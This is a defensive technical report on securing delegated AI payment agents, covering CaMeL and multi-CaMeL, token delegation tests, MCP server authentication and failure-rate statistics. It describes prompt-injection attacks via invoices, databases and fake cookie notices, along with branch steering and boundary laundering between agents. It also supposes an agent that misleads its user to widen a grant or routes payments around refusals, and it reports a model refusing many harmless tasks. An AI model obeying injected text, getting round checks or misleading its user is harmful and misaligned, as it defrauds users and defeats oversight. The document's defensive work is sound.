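Tokens limit what an agent can do after it has been deceived. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, limits how far outside text can influence the agent in the first place. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain the design, which uses two language models and a piece of ordinary software called an interpreter:

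1. A privileged model reads Alice's request but none of the invoices. It writes a plan in a restricted version of the programming language Python.
2. The interpreter runs the plan and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs information from an invoice, a quarantined model reads the document and returns specific values, such as the amount. This model can't call any tools.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
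5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the labels and allows or refuses the call.

A plan for Alice's request might be:

```
for invoice in get_invoices(due="this week"):
    bill = extract(invoice, ["account", "amount", "approved"])
    if bill.approved:
        pay_invoice(payee=bill.account, amount=bill.amount)
```

If an invoice contains a hidden instruction to email Alice's contracts to a stranger, nothing happens, because the plan has no step that sends email. If the invoice lists a fraudster's account number, a policy can block the payment because the number came from the invoice rather than Alice's supplier list.

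A token lets an email service verify that the assistant may send email, but it doesn't show where the text of the message came from, as the labels do. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a system permits email, an injected instruction can still send out sensitive data in a plausible message. A CaMeL policy could refuse to send text from a contract to anyone who isn't allowed to read that contract.

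### What still gets past the plan

CaMeL would still pay the false invoice. The quarantined model correctly extracts the word "approved" from the document, and the interpreter follows the plan, which is to pay approved invoices. A policy could require the approval to come from Alice's accounting system, but the protection would then come from that system's record.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of attack branch steering. The attacker can't add a step to the plan, but can supply false information that selects one of the steps already in it. The researchers studied agents that operate websites by looking at the screen. In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The agent's plan included a step for dismissing such notices, so the agent followed the advertisement to the attacker's site. The researchers also tested two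 defenses, comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking a second model for confirmation, but attacks got past both.

The privileged model can also write a plan that gives documents too much control over the agent's actions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a test in which the user asked an agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a plan with a branch for each tool, so the file's author could choose which tools the agent used. CaMeL's policy checks were off in that test.

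The paper also discusses the two attacks that succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation. One was a payment directed by a document, a kind of attack that CaMeL's designers say it is not meant to stop. The other is doubtful, because the agent had only quoted hotel reviews word for word and the benchmark's text matching counted this as a successful attack. Four independently built systems had trouble with the same few cases, which the paper takes as evidence of a limit on what tracking the flow of information can achieve. That limit seems to apply to Alice's invoices. She wants the documents to determine the payments, so a false document can produce a false payment without breaking any rule about where data may go.

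Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL to check the whole plan before it runs. Their software can enforce the order of actions, such as looking up an approval before making a payment. It can also require an action to happen eventually, which a credential can't do. If the assistant never pays Supplier C, every token check still passes, because a token only permits the payment.

In a test with seven unsafe plans for a computer security team, the extension caught all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The difference isn't surprising, because Nikolaou and colleagues chose rules that CaMeL can't naturally express. They acknowledge that a plan can satisfy every security policy and still not do what the user asked.

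### When one protected agent instructs another

CaMeL's designers built it for a single agent. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that its protection doesn't survive when agents call one another.

In one experiment, a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent each ran CaMeL. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to send the applicants' details to an outside email address. Neither the coordinator nor the database agent changed its plan, but the coordinator included the instruction with the summary in its message to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its privileged model added a step to email the data.

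Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. It could happen in Alice's chain if the assistant pasted an invoice's text into its instructions to the payment agent. The token would show that the assistant had passed on authority, but not which words in the message came from Alice and which from the supplier.

They also prove that the problem isn't limited to their example. Suppose an agent can read untrusted data and use the result of one call in the next. If it has a sub-agent, some request will lead it to put untrusted text into the sub-agent's instructions. If it has only a parent, the parent can call it once, receive the text, and call it again with that text in the new instructions. The proof shows that every such system has at least one vulnerable request, but not how common these requests are.

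Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each call between agents two separate parts:

```
payment_agent(
    message="Pay the invoice described in the variables.",
    variables={"payee": bill.account, "amount": bill.amount}
)
```

The payment agent's privileged model receives only the message. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output, so text from an invoice has to be passed in the variables, where it keeps its labels.

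### The cost in completed tasks

CaMeL's first results came from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reproduces some of those results. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, none of 963 attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 52.8% of banking tasks but only 1.4% of travel tasks. With OpenAI's o4-mini, one attack succeeded, and the agent completed 62.5% of banking tasks and 74.3% of travel tasks.

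*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) described CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. Later tests were less favorable. In an adapted rerun for *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 tasks without an attack, while the paper's own system completed 59. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran the same 97 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, CaMeL completed 49.

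Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and compared three setups: no CaMeL, CaMeL on each agent, and multi-CaMeL. They ran 949 attacks per model in each setup and measured task completion separately, without attacks.

| Model | Successful attacks: none → each agent → multi-CaMeL | Tasks completed: none → each agent → multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% → 0% → 0% | 69.1% → 53.6% → 52.6% |
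| GPT-5.5 | 0% → 0% → 0% | 86.6% → 73.2% → 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% → 0.5% → 0% | 78.4% → 38.1% → 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% → 0.4% → 0% | 76.3% → 42.3% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% → 0% → 0% | 27.8% → 13.4% → 7.2% |

The average attack success rate fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Boundary laundering accounted for all the attacks that got past the individually protected agents.

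Task completion fell less for the stronger models, though GPT-5.5's rate was still about 21 percentage points lower with multi-CaMeL than with no protection. Fable 5's scores are low partly because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks. On the other 45, completion fell from 91.1% to 84.4%.

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so on this benchmark the protection only reduced the number of tasks it completed. But Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks, adapted to the model, might succeed. *AutoDojo* (2026) supports this caution. With a filter in place, a fixed attack on DeepSeek-v4-Pro, another recent model, never succeeded, but attacks that the benchmark generated still succeeded in 13.2% of banking cases.

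Most of the lost tasks failed because CaMeL has to finish its plan before it sees any data. If Supplier C's invoice refers to a separate document for the amount, an ordinary agent can open that document, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan included the step. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that most other defenses also can't support tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent reads.

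Peters-Gill and colleagues also ran their tests without policies on data, so the figures don't measure how many tasks such policies would block. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that in its reruns of CaMeL with one model, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded with the policies off. Turning the policies on stopped every attack, but far fewer tasks succeeded.

The protection reduces performance more for agents that work through a screen. Foerster and colleagues say that their version of CaMeL keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance. The figure is based on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without the protection. The protected agent completed 62 of them when given five attempts, but only 31 on its first. Retrying may be fine when an agent is changing a font, but it isn't safe for an agent to try paying the same invoice five times.

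### A token works only where something checks it

Niyikiza's draft assumes that the enforcement point is honest and follows the verification steps correctly. If the bank's software skips the check on amounts, the €250 limit in the token has no effect.

CaMeL depends on its interpreter in the same way. *The LLMbda Calculus* identifies a gap in the interpreter's label tracking. Suppose a plan starts with "urgent = no" and changes it to "yes" if an invoice contains a request for immediate payment. If there is no such request, the value stays "no" and can keep its trusted label, even though the supplier's text determined the outcome. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that multi-CaMeL inherits this gap, so its current software may not always enforce the separation their argument relies on.

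An enforcement point also controls only the requests that reach it. Suppose the assistant runs on Alice's office computer. Her browser is logged in to the bank, and a settings file contains an API key for an older service that accepts payment files. The assistant then has three ways to move her money:

| Route | What the bank checks | Do Alice's limits apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Payment service | The token chain and the agent's proof | Yes |
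| Bank's website, through her browser | Whether she is logged in | No |
| Older payment-file service | The API key | No |

Alice could keep the assistant off the last two routes by running it on a separate machine that has no saved logins or keys and can reach only the services it needs. The bank could also close the older service for her account.

### What a narrower credential changes

If Alice's software had written three exact payments into the grant before any agent opened an invoice, the bank would have refused the false payment. The assistant's own €250 token gave no such protection, so a narrower credential helps against deception only if its limits come from a source the attacker can't influence.

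A more specific request may make attacks on an agent less likely to succeed. In *AutoDojo*'s banking tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash without any defense, attacks succeeded in 13.9% of cases when the user had fully specified the task and in 66.7% when the user had left the choice of action open. The tasks also differed in other ways, so specificity may not explain the whole gap.

Agents can make wrong payments by mistake, even without an attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues saw sub-agents return data for a similar machine or period when they couldn't find the data requested. The main agent sometimes carried on without noticing, because it had already written its plan. Similarly, an invoice-reading agent that can't open October's folder might return September's invoices, and the assistant might pay them again. A token with three payees and a €2,000 ceiling could allow this, but also listing the invoice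 numbers in the token would prevent it. Narrow limits are often more effective against mistakes than against attacks, because a dishonest supplier can choose an amount within the limits, while a mistaken payment would fall within them only by chance.

An agent might also pursue a goal that nobody intended. Suppose the assistant's developer trained it to leave as few unpaid invoices as possible, and it learned to pay disputed ones too. CaMeL would do little to prevent this, because it protects the privileged model from outside text but relies on that model to plan in the user's interest. A narrower token would limit how much the assistant could spend on disputed invoices. But an agent that keeps pursuing its goal after a refusal might give Alice a misleading reason to widen the grant, or ask another agent to make the payment. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that established methods of confining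 software may not be enough as agents become more strategic and communicate in more complex ways. Someone should therefore investigate repeated refusals, even though the bank blocked each payment.

A narrower token doesn't restrict payments the assistant makes with the API key in the settings file. If Alice lowered her ceiling from €2,000 to €1,750, the older service would still accept a payment of any size. A tighter limit might even make the problem worse, because an agent that the payment service refuses more often has more reason to try another route. To prevent the assistant from using the key, Alice has to remove it from the computer and have the bank cancel it, in case the assistant has already copied it.

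## Testing a chain before relying on it

A bank can adopt a sound token format and still run software that skips one of the checks. A reviewer can find this out by using a test account to send requests that the bank's payment service should refuse. Testing whether the agents choose the right payments requires a different method, because a language model may handle the same invoice differently from one run to the next.

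### Requests the bank should refuse

Suppose the chain uses Asor's token format. The root token lets the assistant create payments of up to €2,000 each to three suppliers until Friday at 17:00, and it limits the chain to three tokens. The payment agent's token allows up to €650 to Supplier B until 11:00. The reviewer holds test keys for every agent and starts testing at 10:00 on Friday.

Asor's draft announces a set of test vectors, which are prepared chains that every implementation must either accept or refuse. The last column shows which cases the draft's list covers.

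| Step | Request | Expected result | In the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €650 to Supplier B with no token | Refuse | No |
| 2 | The same payment with the valid chain | Pay | Yes |
| 3 | Widened scope: the child has "payments.*", the root only "payments.create" | Refuse | Yes |
| 4 | Raised limit: the child allows €2,500 | Refuse | Yes |
| 5 | Exceeded amount: €651 with the valid €650 token | Refuse | No |
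| 6 | Another parent: this week's child with next week's root | Refuse | Yes |
| 7 | Excess depth: a fourth token | Refuse | Yes |
| 8 | Late expiry: the child lasts until 18:00 | Refuse | Yes |
| 9 | Revoked parent: the root is on the bank's list of canceled tokens | Refuse | No |
| 10 | Replay: an accepted request, sent again with the same proof | Refuse | No |
| 11 | Wrong audience: the token names another bank | Refuse | No |
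| 12 | Unknown constraint: the child contains "matches_invoice" | Refuse | No |
| 13 | Wrong signer: a stranger's key signed the child | Refuse | No |

Step 2 matters because a service that refuses everything would pass all the other steps. The reviewer should repeat step 2 between the later steps, in case the service has crashed or blocked the test account. They should also check the account balance as well as the error messages.

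Each bad request should contain only one fault, because the bank stops at the first failed check. If the reviewer edits the scope in step 3 without signing the token again, the bank rejects the signature and never compares the scopes. Step 8 has to run before 17:00, because once the root has expired, a refusal wouldn't show that the bank had compared the two expiry times. In step 6, next week's root must already be valid and belong to the same assistant, so that only the parent hash is wrong.

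For step 7, the reviewer needs to know which draft the bank follows, because Niyikiza's rules would allow a fourth token with the same maximum. Step 9 needs its own root token, or the cancellation would spoil the remaining steps. The reviewer should also record how long the bank keeps accepting the canceled token. If the bank refreshes its list every minute, it should start refusing the token within about a minute after the cancellation is published.

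The list of offline vectors omits replay and revocation, perhaps because they depend on the bank's records. It also omits audience, which is more surprising. Asor requires every token to name an audience, but the draft's eight verification steps don't include checking it. The steps also don't specify whose key may sign a child token, which is the reason for step 13.

The announced vectors also cover errors in how software reads a token. If a token contains two limits with the same name, one of €650 and one of €6,500, one program might use the first and another the second. Asor requires services to reject such duplicates. They must also reject values that aren't finite numbers, because a careless comparison with such a value can approve any amount.

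### What *Delegation Without Trust* examined

Many agent systems have no such checks to test. In *Delegation Without Trust* (31 August 2026), Dantuluri and Sundi looked at four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that gains permissions its task doesn't need, and a compromised sub-agent. From these they derived eight requirements: traceable delegation, narrower authority at each hop, proof of possession, short-lived credentials, key rotation, revocation, a complete audit log, and enforcement outside the model.

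| System | Method | Requirements met by default | Threats stopped by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.10 | Ran a scripted agent | None | None |
| CrewAI 1.15.13 | Inspected the code | None | None |
| AutoGen 0.7.5 | Inspected the code | None | None |
| Model Context Protocol, July 2026 authorization rules | Read the specification | Short lifetimes, and five others in part | Stolen tokens, in part |

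The paper also rates nine standards and token formats based on their specifications, and none meets all eight requirements. DPoP, for example, provides only proof of possession. Macaroons and Biscuit support narrowing but not key rotation. These ratings involve judgment, and the paper's two ratings of the Model Context Protocol disagree. One gives it partial coverage of key rotation and revocation but none of audit, while the other gives it partial coverage of audit but none of key rotation or revocation.

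Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker in about 160 lines of Python. It issues a narrower token at each hop and checks every tool call. The broker blocked their examples of all four threats, resisted 11 attacks on its own design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. In another test, an attacker who could present the victim's workload identity was able to use a stolen token. They had expected this, because the design depends on nobody being able to fake that identity.

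The forged tokens were random or altered, and any working signature check rejects practically all such tokens, so testing a large number of them adds little evidence. The tests used no live model, and the broker isn't connected to any of the frameworks. The code isn't public, so others can't rerun the tests. The broker stops a confused deputy only when the misuse falls outside the agent's grant.

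The finding about the frameworks is better supported, though it describes their defaults and not what a particular company has added. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a separate audit by Mellafe Zuvic, which covered LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's agent toolkit. By default, none of them checked the actual arguments of each call before running it.

### How deployed servers authenticate

Other researchers have measured what tool servers do in practice. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used two search engines for internet-connected systems to find live servers that use the Model Context Protocol. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) combined eleven sources and tested how the servers behaved. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) examined published code. It was written for Astrix, a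 security company that sells products in this area.

| Study | Date | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Published May 2026 | 7,973 live servers | 40.55% had no authentication, 29.00% used static tokens or API keys, and 30.45% used OAuth |
| Padilla | Scans in July 2026 | 414 live servers, from 640 confirmed | 91.8% had no OAuth |
| Skverer | Published October 2025 | More than 5,200 open-source servers | 88% needed credentials, 53% relied on static secrets, and 8.5% used OAuth |

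About 70% of the servers Zhou and colleagues sampled had no OAuth, compared with 91.8% of the servers in Padilla's sample. The samples differ, and servers without a login are easier to test, which may have raised Padilla's figure. Neither scan could reach servers inside company networks. The population of servers also changes fast. Of the 464 servers in one of Padilla's scans, 41.6% had disappeared three days later.

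An open server isn't necessarily dangerous. Zhou and colleagues checked a random sample of the servers without authentication and found that most were tests or demonstrations, but one let anybody query more than 5,000 customer records.

Using OAuth doesn't guarantee security either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in each. At 114 of them, an anonymous program could register itself as a client and choose the web address that would receive users' authorization codes. An attacker who tricked a user into approving the request could then collect the user's code and exchange it for a token. The 119 aren't typical of the study's 2,428 OAuth servers, because the researchers tested only those that allowed automatic registration and let them complete a login.

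There is less evidence about the agents that call these servers. *AI Identity* cites a survey in which 45.6% of organizations ran agents on shared API keys and 21.9% treated agents as independent identities, but gives no sample size with the figures. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a count of 24,008 secrets leaked in MCP configuration files on public GitHub pages, of which 2,117 were valid.

### What 300 clean runs prove

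A token check should always give the same answer for the same request, time and records, so one wrong answer reveals a defect, and repeating a test that passed adds little. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) tests a system for keeping credentials away from the model. Every probe had the expected outcome, and the paper describes this as a functional check on a small, hand-picked sample, not an estimate of a pass rate.

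An agent's behavior does need a rate. Suppose a reviewer runs Alice's task 300 times with different invoices and sees no wrong payment. If *p* is the true chance of a wrong payment in one run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

So the test is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs.

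| Runs with no wrong payment | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An assistant that pays invoices every week, with a 1% error rate per run, would have about a 41% chance of making at least one wrong payment in a year. An agent that fails on average once in 200 runs would pass the 300-run test without a mistake 22% of the time. If the reviewer sees one wrong payment in 300 runs, the upper bound on the error rate rises to about 1.6%.

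The calculation also assumes that the test invoices resemble the ones the agent will receive. If the reviewer uses ten invoices thirty times each, the 300 runs mostly show how the agent handles those ten. In the extreme case, where the agent always handles a given invoice the same way, the test has only ten independent results and the upper bound is 26%.

Attackers make the assumption harder to defend, because they look for inputs that the reviewer didn't try. In the *AutoDojo* tests described earlier, newly generated attacks got past a setup that had stopped a fixed attack every time. So a clean result against last year's hidden instructions doesn't establish a 1% bound for next year's. The result also applies only to the model and instructions that the reviewer tested, so a new model needs a new set of runs.

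The reviewer has to count missed payments too, since an agent that pays nobody never makes a wrong payment. The reviewer should also record every wrong payment the agent attempted, even if the bank refused it. Otherwise, a strict token could hide the fact that an agent often tries to pay the wrong supplier.

### OWASP's identity risk and the evidence to request

OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software security risks, published a list of ten risks for AI agents in December 2025. According to OWASP (2025), more than 100 experts contributed. The third risk is "Identity and Privilege Abuse" (ASI03), which Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) summarize in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* as leaked credentials that let agents operate far beyond their intended scope. *AI Identity* adds that the entry explicitly covers the abuse of delegation chains and inherited roles,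 and that the list offers mitigations but does not define an identity protocol.

Security vendors' summaries give more concrete cases. Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* mentions agents that keep login keys in memory and agents that delegate authority without limiting its scope. In an example from PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03*, an attacker registers an agent under a name like "Admin Helper" so that other agents trust it. Both companies recommend short-lived credentials limited to one task and a fresh authorization check for each action.

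The list treats goal hijacking and tool misuse as separate risks. A reviewer who looked only at ASI03 could approve a chain that pays Supplier B's false invoice, because every identity and permission in that case was valid.

A vendor's statement that it "supports OAuth" or "addresses ASI03" is poor evidence of how its system behaves. A reviewer should ask for records that somebody else can check:

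| Claim | Evidence to request |
|---|---|
| Each agent has its own identity | Logs of one payment in which the user and every agent have separate names |
| Agents have only the access they need | An inventory of every credential the agent's machine can reach, with its owner, scope and expiry |
| Authority only narrows | The requests and responses from the steps above, run against the live software version |
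| Cancellation works | The times at which somebody canceled a parent token and the service first refused its child |
| The agent rarely pays wrongly | The test inputs, number of runs, all failures, the model version and who wrote the tests |

### What to repair first

A small business or an overworked security team may not be able to fix everything at once. It should start with an inventory, as *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* recommends, because nobody can replace a key they don't know about. The repairs then depend on one another:

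1. Replace shared keys. While an old key still works, a thief can use it to bypass every later improvement. As *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out, a service that accepts a static key can't distinguish the intended agent from a compromised one. After the replacement, the team should send a request with the old key and confirm that the service refuses it.
2. Separate the agent from the user. The bank can't apply a limit to the assistant alone, or cancel its access without locking Alice out, until it can tell the two apart.
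3. Narrow the leaf token, the one that the last agent presents. A list of payees and a maximum amount reduce the damage from both attacks and mistakes, and the bank can check them without keeping a record of earlier payments.
4. Add totals and approval for irreversible actions. Totals need a live record that every payment service shares, and approvals take up Alice's time. Once the token excludes strangers and large amounts, the bank has fewer payments to refer to her, and she is less likely to approve them by reflex.

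*Agent Authenticator* supports the first three repairs. In five incidents involving coding agents or developers' credentials, it identified secrets that any nearby program could read, permissions far broader than the task required, and services that couldn't distinguish an agent from its user. It also found safeguards that ran inside the agent they were supposed to restrain, so the team should put the new limits at the bank or in a separate gateway.

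The one exception to this order is that Alice shouldn't wait for the fourth repair if the agent can already send large payments. She can ask her bank to lower the account's daily transfer limit or require her confirmation for every payment, then relax the restriction once the narrower tokens work.
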